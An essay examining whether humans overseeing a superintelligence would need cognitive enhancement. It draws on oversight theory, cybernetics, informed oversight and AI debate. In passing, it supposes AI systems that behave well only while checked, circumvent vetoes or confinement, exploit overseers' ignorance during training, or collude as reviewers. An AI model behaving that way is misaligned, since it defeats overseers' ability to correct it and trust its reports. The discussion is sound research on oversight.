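# Would the overseers of a superintelligence have to be enhanced humans?

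## The argument that overseers would have to be enhanced

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person watches what an AI system does and can approve, correct or stop it. Many laws and ethical guidelines call for it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight works only if the overseer can recognise a bad decision. A human overseer might not be able to do that with a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 that machines might outpace the people in charge of them.

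One argument is that ordinary people could not follow a superintelligence's decisions, so its overseers would have to be enhanced humans. These are people whose cognitive ability has been raised by a biological or neural intervention, such as a gene edit or a brain implant. Someone who works with good AI tools is AI-assisted rather than enhanced, because the tools leave the person's own mind unchanged.

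### The four premises

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

1. Ordinary people cannot understand a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Meaningful oversight requires such understanding.
3. Enhancement can supply the understanding in time.
4. Enhanced people would use it on behalf of everyone else.

The conclusion is that oversight of a superintelligence should pass to enhanced humans.

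Premise 1 is that there is a comprehension gap, a difference between what an AI's decision rests on and what its overseer can understand of it. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that ordinary people cannot be the overseers, and premises 3 and 4 imply that enhanced people can. These two halves of the argument can fail separately, with very different results. If enhancement comes too late, ordinary people will still not be competent overseers, so nobody will be, which is a reason not to build the system. If oversight does not require understanding, much of the reason for enhancing overseers disappears, even if enhancement works well. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that enhancement is better than the alternatives, such as giving ordinary overseers better AI tools or not building superintelligence.

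The relevant evidence differs for each premise. For premise 1, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge AI answers, and from chess and mathematics, where machines already outdo experts. Premise 2 is partly a theoretical question, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. There is also evidence from experiments in which weaker AI models supervise stronger ones, and from hospitals, government agencies and AI companies, whose staff already oversee systems they only partly understand. For premise 3, the evidence comes from genetics and neuroscience, and also from forecasts of AI progress, because "in time" sets a deadline. Premise 4 is a question for political philosophy and for whatever psychologists can learn about value drift, meaning changes that enhancement causes in what a person cares about.

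Premises 1 and 4 are more closely related than they seem. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of good government all assume that the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds. For instance, citizens can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. Rost considers an AI that holds authority over people and finds structural failures on four of six tests of governance. He also finds that checks which normally operate independently start to weaken together, because each depends on the same capacity for oversight. His reasoning also applies to enhanced overseers, although they are a different case. Enhancement that narrowed the gap between the overseers and the AI could open another between the overseers and everyone else. This is one reason the philosopher John Danaher's analysis of enhancement as a remedy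 for rule by algorithm deals with politics as well as technology.

### What meaningful oversight requires

Premise 2 depends on what "meaningful" means. An official who signs whatever the machine produces is overseeing it only on paper. In meaningful oversight the overseer can tell when something is wrong and can change the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most developed account. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

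- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation in which the person has to decide;
- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it; and
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due.

On this account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds principles from the psychology of work, on the grounds that people in dull or pointless jobs make poor overseers.

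The definition of epistemic access matters most for the argument about enhancement, and it is fairly undemanding. Overseers should know what the system is doing, which risks exist, how they can intervene and what would happen if they did. They may be unsure or even ignorant about the rest, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. Sterz and colleagues suggest that explanations of an AI's output could improve epistemic access, but they do not make explanations a condition of it. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and leave "sufficient" deliberately vague because a factory robot and a university admissions system call for different levels of knowledge. The definition therefore does not require an overseer to understand how the AI reached its decision, and whether that understanding is necessary depends on the risk.

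### An example: licensing a drug

Suppose a medicines regulator must decide whether to license an AI-designed drug. She can refuse the licence, so she has causal power. She is alert and free to decide as she sees fit, and she wants to protect patients. But she may lack epistemic access, because the AI chose the molecule for reasons she cannot follow.

How serious that is depends on what exactly she fails to understand. There are at least four candidates:

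- The decision itself, meaning which molecule, at what dose, for which patients. The application states this, and she can read it.
- The reasons for the decision, such as why the AI preferred this molecule to thousands of others. The comprehension gap is likely to be widest here.
- The consequences, meaning what the drug does to the people who take it. A clinical trial can reveal a good deal about this even if nobody grasps the reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts.
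- The system that made the decision, including what it is aiming at and whether it would behave in the same way if nobody were checking.

The argument for enhanced overseers needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "understanding", but it can shift between these senses without anyone noticing. If "understanding" means understanding reasons, premise 1 is plausible, because ordinary people probably could not follow a superintelligence's reasons. But premise 2 is then too strong, because regulators approve drugs without that kind of understanding. If "understanding" means knowing the consequences, premise 2 is hard to deny, but premise 1 becomes doubtful, because trials let ordinary people find out about consequences.

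A trial would miss a harm that takes twenty years to appear. If the AI's aims differed from its makers', it could also arrange a harm that trials don't measure. The regulator could not rely on test results alone to oversee such a system, and would need some insight into its reasons or into the system itself. Premise 2 is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes are irreversible or where the AI may be working against its overseers.

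Rost reaches a similar point from political theory. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can accept such an authority without understanding its reasoning, because they can look at its track record. But Raz limited this to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance independently, and Rost points out that a very large difference in capability threatens that ability too.

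A comprehension gap can also damage the other conditions, though less directly. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A superintelligence that could get around a refusal would make the regulator's veto a pseudo-option, and understanding the system better would not by itself restore it. The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable than participants who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

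An overseer can also lose the ability to evaluate an AI's work through lack of practice, even if the AI is not superintelligent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI, and asks when that lawyer loses the instinct for spotting a strategic omission. The obvious remedy for this loss is more practice.

### Modest and radical enhancement

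Modest enhancement would bring a person to the top of the present human range or slightly past it, while radical enhancement would go far beyond that. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes in the radical category both brain implants and "brain emulations", which are software copies of a human brain that engineers could then enlarge.

Premises 3 and 4 are in tension over how much to enhance overseers. By definition a superintelligence far exceeds the best humans, so an overseer only slightly better than the best humans would still face most of the gap. Premise 3 therefore seems to call for radical enhancement. But ordinary people would find a radically enhanced person harder to understand and trust, which weakens premise 4. Modest enhancement would fit premise 4 better but leave most of the gap in place.

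*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an enhanced human, or a group of them, should become the superintelligence, which would remove the need for an overseer. Its author thinks the internals of an AI much more capable than its makers will be incomprehensible. The author would select candidates for traits such as a long record of helping others, but admits that this still means "trusting someone to be Good".

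### Two different jobs for enhanced humans

Some people who favour enhancement as an answer to AI want enhanced humans to oversee a superintelligence for as long as it runs. These overseers would either judge its decisions themselves or act as intermediaries, who understand the AI on behalf of ordinary people and report to them. Others want enhanced humans to work as researchers and find out how to make a superintelligence safe before anyone builds one.

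The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, in *We have to Upgrade* (2023), comes close to the first proposal. He argued that unenhanced humans would lose control soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and that there is no good outcome for humans unless they become superintelligent too. On premise 3, he guessed that it would take about 15 years to learn how to upgrade people and about 6 years for humans to lose control, with wide error bars on both. On these estimates enhancement would arrive roughly nine years late, so he concluded that people should work to speed up enhancement and delay the loss of control. McCaleb wrote about humans in general rather than a small group that would answer to the rest, but he did worry about "super powerful humans without an increase in wisdom".

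Related proposals involve brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks they could cut the communication loop between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds and so leave humans some "meaningful agency", according to FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* (2023). *AI as IA* (2025) reports Elon Musk's reasoning that AI will make humans obsolete unless they merge with it. Both ideas aim to keep humans involved or competitive, but neither sets out a detailed role for overseers. The blogger niplav concludes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that nobody has explained in enough detail how such interfaces would lead to AI going well.

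Carl Shulman's *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), a reply to McCaleb, grants that enhancement could help if it were available at scale before AGI. But Shulman wrote that the methods under discussion would not let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI research would keep improving the AI while human brains stayed much the same. Any benefit would have to come from better decisions at the start, such as successfully aligning early AGI (getting it to pursue the goals people intend). If Shulman is right, enhanced humans might be useful as researchers but would soon stop being useful as overseers.

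Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, accept the second proposal and reject the first. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), answers "No." They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse that could compete is possible in principle, but it would not have arrived until well after the car.

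*Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, explains what they want from enhancement. They believe that the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely looks right, much as the alchemists could not tell that their methods would never make gold. In their view, handing the problem to an AI does not help, because people could not check whether its proposal was safe. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might do better, chiefly because they might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they do not. The page describes this enhancement as modest and very uncertain, but as the most promising of several options that deserve investment.

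On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that there is an enormous gulf in thinking and motivation between humans and AI, and a similarly large "comprehensibility gap", whereas modestly smarter humans would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This is a reason to trust enhanced researchers, so it supports something like premise 4. A reader could easily take the phrase "comprehensibility gap" for premise 1, but the passage does not say that a superintelligence needs enhanced overseers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They expect the problem to be tractable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the outset, become smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

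The proposals differ most in timing. Enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development," according to the supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares envision many enhanced researchers working for years or decades. They do not think such a group could win a race against AI companies, so in their plan the companies have to stop first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes the strategy of the institute's leadership in the same order, with a global pause as step one and "enhanced human labor" as step two. They therefore treat the deadline in premise 3 as one that governments can move, while anyone who wants enhanced overseers as AI development continues has to take it as given.

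Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), also supports human intelligence amplification (HIA) to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He credits Yudkowsky with the plan for solving alignment and cites Yudkowsky's judgement as one of his own reasons. He also argues that a society with many more brilliant people would have less need of AGI to cure diseases or create wealth. It would produce more of the ideas that good outcomes depend on, which matter most when the first failure is fatal and nobody can learn by trial and error. And if many people who were plainly more capable than today's AI researchers said that AGI was too dangerous to build, those researchers would find it harder to continue. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the objection that some enhanced people would work on AGI themselves, but leaves a full reply for later. None of his reasons requires an enhanced person to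 understand a superintelligence's decisions.

The research proposal doesn't fully close the comprehension gap. Suppose the enhanced researchers announce after twenty years that they know how to build a safe superintelligence. Ordinary people would have to decide whether to let them go ahead, and might be no better able to check the solution than the regulator was to follow the AI's choice of molecule. But they would make that decision only once, about the work of other humans, and without the pressure of a race. Standing overseers would ask for the public's trust for as long as the machine was running.

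## Does controlling something require understanding it?

The main arguments for premise 2 come from AI alignment research and from earlier work in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, done when computers played chess at the level of a fair amateur. None of these arguments was meant to justify enhanced overseers. They differ widely in how much an overseer has to know. Some require only that the overseer learn of results promptly, while one requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the AI knows.

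### Machines too fast to criticise

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that machines can do nothing original and that their makers can therefore always step in and correct them. His counterexample was programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

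Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they can build. But that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, and he did not rule out a delay of generations. Criticism that arrives so late changes nothing, so he concluded that understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

He illustrated the danger with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. A patient may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body no longer signals what position it is in. Similarly, people may have a working off switch and not know when to press it. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

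But the patient and the owner both lack timely information about results, rather than explanations. The patient needs to feel where his legs are and could manage without knowing any anatomy. The owner needs a weekly count of bottles made and sold, and it hardly matters whether he knows how the machinery works. Such information is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access, and is much less than an understanding of the machine's reasons.

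Greater intelligence alone would not solve Wiener's problem either, because he describes a gap in speed, which he points out arises even when the machine is no cleverer than its operators. A brilliant overseer who needs a day to review each decision cannot supervise an AI that makes a thousand an hour. Enhancement would help only if it made the overseer faster, which is what Buterin hopes brain-computer interfaces will do.

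A simpler remedy is to make the machine wait for approval before it takes any step that nobody can reverse, though a company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. For machines that people cannot interrupt in time, Wiener advised making quite sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers have to do this before the machine starts, so it cannot be left to overseers who arrive later.

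### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made a more general argument in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety applies to any regulator, a person or device meant to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. Variety is the number of different possibilities. A regulator that responds the same way to two different disturbances will get two different outcomes. To keep the outcome constant, it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

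Suppose the wind pushes a ship 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees off course, each equally often. The helmsman can see how far off course the ship is, and steers back by one of the corrections available to him. The table shows the remaining error.

| Wind pushes the ship by | Helmsman can correct by 0°, 1°, 2° or 3° | Helmsman can correct by 0° or 2° | Helmsman cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
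| 1° | 0° | 1° | 1° |
| 2° | 0° | 0° | 2° |
| 3° | 0° | 1° | 3° |
| Number of different outcomes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Ashby proved that the number of outcomes can never fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With four winds and two corrections, the helmsman can't do better than two outcomes. The law also has a form in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

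H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

Here D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. If a helmsman always responds to the same wind in the same way, H(R|D) is zero, which leaves H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). Ashby's phrase for this is "only variety can destroy variety." For example, four equally likely winds have 2 bits of uncertainty and two equally likely corrections have 1 bit, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the ship's course must remain.

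The law seems to support premise 2. A superintelligence could do far more different things than any person could tell apart or respond to, so much of what it did would escape control. An enhanced overseer could tell apart and respond to more of them, so less would escape.

The reply is that the overseer only has to match the variety of the outcomes it cares about, which may be far smaller than the variety of the system's internal workings. If keeping the ship within one degree of its course is good enough, the helmsman with only two corrections succeeds in every wind. Ashby gave a looser version of the law for cases where different disturbances lead to the same outcome anyway. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, gives it as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety measured on a logarithmic scale and K is buffering, the amount by which variety falls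 without any active response.

Ashby compared a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows to the same slight disturbance, while a fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust. Keeping an AI on a computer with no outside connection works like the shell. Overseers who rely on this don't need to follow what the AI is doing, though a superintelligence might find a way out. Overseers who judge its decisions one by one are in the fencer's position and do need to follow what it is doing.

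A working off switch is an even simpler case. Ashby's proof assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Refusal breaks that assumption because it produces the same outcome whatever the AI has proposed. The medicines regulator can refuse every AI-designed drug and be certain that none of them will harm anyone. If she also wants the benefits, she needs only two responses, approval and refusal, but she has to match them to the right drugs. Ashby's law gives the number of distinctions an overseer must draw, but not how hard they are to draw.

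Ashby's law of requisite variety also doesn't specify where the extra variety should come from, so a team or a computer would do as well as a larger brain. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called Ashby's idea "a limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable law, and warned that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook ways of designing a controller. Ashby would have accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table.

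### Whether a regulator needs a model

Ashby later worked with the engineer Roger Conant on a theorem that sounds even closer to premise 2. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they count a regulator as successful when it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They prove that the simplest such regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way.

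The proof is short. Suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes meets the same state with different responses, and that these lead to different outcomes. Using one response a little more often and the other a little less would make the outcomes more uneven, which would lower their entropy. That is impossible, because the best regulators already make the entropy as low as it can be. So all the responses the regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest. The result is a rule that assigns one response to every state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

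A model in this sense can be very crude. The helmsman with two corrections steers back 0 degrees in the two weaker winds and 2 degrees in the two stronger ones. His model of the wind has two states and includes nothing about how weather works. The theorem also concerns predictable outcomes, which need not be good. A helmsman who ran the ship aground every time would reduce the entropy to zero too.

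Conant and Ashby assume that the statistics of the system stay the same or change slowly. A superintelligence that wanted to get past its overseer would change its behaviour in response to the overseer's rule, so we can infer little from the theorem about the case that worries people most.

Conant and Ashby's paper is more useful to the debate about oversight where it distinguishes two ways of regulating. An error-controlled regulator acts after something has gone wrong, while a cause-controlled regulator detects the cause and acts before the error occurs. Cows regulate their temperature in both ways. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby call error control primitive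 and inferior because some error has to happen before the regulator responds, so it can never remove all the variation.

Judging an AI by its results is error control, which works well when mistakes are small and recoverable but is useless when the first mistake is fatal. Overseers then need to detect the causes of mistakes, but even that may not require understanding the reasons behind them. A cow can respond to the weather without understanding it because its nerves detect the change. An overseer might similarly watch for warning signs, such as an AI seeking access that its task does not require, but it is difficult to know in advance which signs to watch for.

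### Ants in charge of humans

Ashby's regulator at least knows which outcomes it wants. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts that people would know what to want from a superintelligence. It would probably have options that no human could have dreamed of, and human concepts would fit them badly. Nobody can give an example of such an option, because then a human would have thought of it. So Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, as the ants themselves conceive of them. He writes seven short memoirs by these humans, each describing a different kind of alignment:

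1. The humans care only about tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study the world, so when a disease kills the ants they have no idea what to do. Limiting an AI to jobs that people can already describe would have the same drawback.
2. The humans may act freely and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. This is what can happen when an AI pursues a reward that only stands in for what people want. The ants could not have foreseen the farms and cannot grasp the idea of one afterwards.
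3. The humans may study in their free time, but what they do for the ants stays the same. They soon identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies collapse all the same. An AI that learned only to copy human actions might be as little help.
4. The humans may inform the ants but not intervene. They manage to tell them where food and predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease. This counts against relying on an AI that only answers questions.
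5. The humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal treatment is off limits, and many colonies die. An AI confined to familiar kinds of action would have to leave its best remedies unused too.
6. The humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting ants, while the ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to spread too. Fixing a few untouchable values in advance could close off such possibilities for people.
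7. The humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. A council decides, amid controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question even has an answer, and suspects that the council would end up applying its own idea of what is good for ants.

In Conitzer's scenarios, when the ants restrict the humans to actions that ants can understand, the ants die of a disease that the humans might have stopped. When they allow the humans more freedom, they lose most of their control over what happens. This is a good argument that overseers need to understand a superintelligence to get its full benefit. It is a weaker argument that they need to understand it to stay safe, since a tightly restricted AI might just be less useful. Conitzer grants that some of the scenarios may be "not that bad" and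 that people might settle for them.

The analogy also leaves out that people, unlike ants, have a general method for testing what they do not understand. An ant cannot conceive of a clinical trial, such as treating half the colonies with an antifungal and counting the survivors. The analogy is fair for decisions whose effects people could not describe or measure, but poor for a drug whose effect on patients' survival they can measure.

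Conitzer deliberately excludes enhancement. His "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption allows knowledge, culture and tools to improve and people to talk to the AI, but human brains stay roughly as they are. He does not argue that enhancement would fail. The proposal for enhanced overseers drops this assumption, which raises the question of how much enhancement an ant would need.

A modestly enhanced ant might be cleverer than any other ant, but it would know no more about fungal infection. To judge the antifungal on its merits, it would need language, some biology and the idea of evidence, which together require something like a human mind. An ant's brain has roughly 250,000 neurons and a human brain about 86 billion, over 300,000 times as many. Neuron counts are a crude guide to intelligence, but the comparison gives some idea of how radical the enhancement would have to be. Conitzer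 remarks that ants would have to be different from what they are to comprehend the options in the seventh memoir. An ant with a human mind would have to work out what ordinary ants want from the outside, much as the council does.

All this depends on the gap being as large as the one between ants and humans, and Conitzer lists several reasons why it might not be. Human intelligence may already be near the limit, in which case a superintelligence would understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. Modestly enhanced humans might then be able to oversee it, but so might ordinary specialists with good tools. Conitzer doubts that we are near the limit, because humans appeared so recently. He finds it more plausible that language and culture can keep extending human understanding, but that would be enough only if nothing important were permanently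 impossible for humans to understand. He mentions quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century.

He thinks it is more realistic to expect an AI that is vastly superior in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but inferior in others. Its overseers would face a problem closer to Wiener's than to the ants'. A third possibility is an AI that imitates people well enough to be dangerous but understands rather little, in which case its behavior would have no deep reasons for an overseer to understand. Or the AI might be able to build a superintelligence without being one itself, and the important decision would be whether to let it do so.

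The last item on his list is an AI that surpasses people intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. Ordinary people could supply that knowledge. Enhancing them would add nothing to it and might even take some of it away.

### Overseers who know less than the AI

Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment succeeds and asks whether anyone would want it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a problem that arises earlier, during training. Suppose an overseer scores each of the AI's actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. An overseer who lacks relevant information that the AI has may give the wrong action a high score. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight.

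Imagine that the medicines regulator's scores train the AI that designs the drugs. The AI can propose molecule A, which is safe, or molecule B, which does slightly better on every test she knows of but damages the liver after twenty years. She can't predict the damage, though the AI can, so she gives A seven points and B eight. Training then makes the AI more likely to propose molecules like B.

This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, because training rewards it for finding whatever the regulator scores most highly, and some of what it finds will score highly because of what she doesn't know. Without the AI's help, she might also have picked a harmful molecule, but only by bad luck.

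She could instead reward only actions whose benefits she can foresee herself. The AI would then gain nothing by using knowledge she lacks. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator and defends the design with physics nobody can follow. Like Conitzer's ants, people can either approve the proposal and see what happens or refuse it. Refusing every such proposal would permanently rule out a large range of things the AI might do for them.

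Christiano's solution is an overseer who is better informed than the AI, and he has tried to define this. Roughly, the overseer's beliefs "dominate" the AI's if, after hearing both their estimates of some quantity, you would always go with the overseer's, whatever else you learned about the two sets of beliefs. Such an overseer would have known about the liver damage. This is a more demanding standard for the overseer than in any other argument for premise 2, and on the face of it no ordinary person could meet it for a superintelligence.

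But knowing what an AI knows requires less than fully understanding how it works. Christiano illustrates this with linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though designing one by hand would have taken the user much longer. An overseer could be well informed about such a system without retracing every step of its calculation.

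Overseers can sometimes rely on a track record too. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for stating theorems without proving them. Someone who had checked many of them and found them correct could reasonably trust the next one without knowing how he arrived at it. Christiano accepts this kind of inference, but it fails if the source tells the truth to win trust that it plans to exploit later.

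Suppose an overseer thinks an AI is three times as likely to be always honest as to be honest only when she can check its answers. Both possibilities predict a perfect record on the questions she checks, so after a thousand correct answers the odds are still three to one. The record is good evidence that the AI is competent, but it is no evidence about what the AI does when nobody can check. To learn that, she would need to know something about what goes on inside the AI.

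An enhanced human is one candidate for the better-informed overseer, but the overseer has to know more than the present version of the AI and then more than the next one. Christiano's proposals therefore use teams of people and AI assistants that become more capable along with the AI in training, or a debate between two AIs in front of a human judge. An enhanced overseer could soon fall behind, as Shulman objected to McCaleb. Christiano's methods may fail if some reasoning works but people fundamentally cannot understand it, however large the team, and he leaves open whether such reasoning exists.

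### Patients, boards and experts

People are used to being in charge of experts whose work they do not understand. A patient decides whether to have an operation without following the surgeon's reasons for choosing a technique. A company's board approves a bridge that none of its members could design.

Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the patient or the board) relies on an agent who may have other interests and usually knows more. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes its similarity to the alignment problem and points out that economists use "agency rents" to measure what the principal loses when control is imperfect. On this view, an overseer's ignorance leads to losses, such as the occasional needless operation, but those losses may be acceptable.

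Wiener gave a less reassuring example, the clever Greek slave in ancient Rome, who he thought must often have dominated a less intelligent master rather than obeyed him. The master had every legal power, including a power of punishment that no patient has over a surgeon. But he may have lacked institutions like those that make up for a patient's limited understanding of the surgeon's work.

Patients can judge a surgeon's track record without understanding surgery, by asking how many previous patients recovered. This works because surgeons perform many similar operations and the results soon become apparent. It would also work for a superintelligence that repeated routine tasks. It would be little use for a decision that comes up only once, or against an AI that behaved well only while people could check.

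The patient can also get a second opinion, and the board can hire another engineering firm to check the design. Laypeople have various ways to choose between experts who disagree, but they first need rivals who are about equally good and reasonably independent. A superintelligence's only equals might be other AIs, perhaps trained on the same data by the same company, and these could easily share its mistakes.

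Liability is the third support. A careless surgeon can lose money or the right to practise, so surgeons have a reason to take care even when the patient can't tell careful work from careless work. Nobody can punish an AI in quite that way. A court could hold its maker liable, but only if the harm left someone able to sue and the court could establish who was at fault.

Courts usually decide whether a surgeon was negligent by asking other surgeons what a competent colleague would have done. Other surgeons also give the second opinions, and they know which operations are hard enough to excuse a poor record. In each case somebody understands the expert's work, although the person in charge does not. If nobody could understand a superintelligence's work, all three checks would weaken together, as Rost predicts.

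Enhanced humans might therefore be more useful as reviewers than as decision-makers, checking an AI's work so that ordinary people could still decide. But other AI systems could also review the work, and they would have a much better chance of keeping up with it. Their reviews would be reliable only if they did not share the AI's faults or cooperate with it against the people they reported to.

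## What a weaker checker can verify

People can often check work that they could not have produced. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, because the smaller factor, 83, is the twenty-third prime. But anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company set as a challenge, yet a laptop could check a proposed pair in a fraction of a second.

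Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with two classes of problem. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains many problems that are not in P. An overseer whose questions all belonged to NP could demand evidence with every answer, and would not need to know how the AI found the answer.

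For many questions, a checker has to do more than look at the answer to tell whether it is right. If a superhuman program recommends a move in the board game Go, a novice can't tell from the move whether it is good. The number of primes below a trillion is 37,607,912,018, but nothing about that figure shows that it is correct.

### Questioning an expert whom nobody trusts

A weaker checker could ask the expert questions. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones.

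Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks, "Did I swap them?" If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, although he still cannot see the difference.

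This works for much harder problems too. In the early 1990s the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any question in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

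*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result does not carry over directly to the oversight of AI, because it needs a mathematical description of the whole computation. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected.

### Two AIs and a judge

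*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) avoids this obstacle by adding a second AI. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each AI's only goal is to win. The paper compares this to a game of Go between two strong players, in which a novice cannot evaluate the opening move but can count the score at the end.

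"AI Safety via Debate" proves that if both debaters play as well as possible, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, and one who checks a single AI's answer can decide questions in NP. The judge can decide harder questions if a rival AI looks for a flaw in the answer, and harder ones still if the first AI replies. Further turns extend this range up to PSPACE.

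Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are from 1 to 64. There are 18, but Alice says 19. Her opponent, Bob, is honest. In each round, Alice has to split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her previous figure. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
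|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The judge never sees the true counts and only has to decide at the end whether 51 is prime. Because 51 is 3 × 17, it is not prime, and Alice loses.

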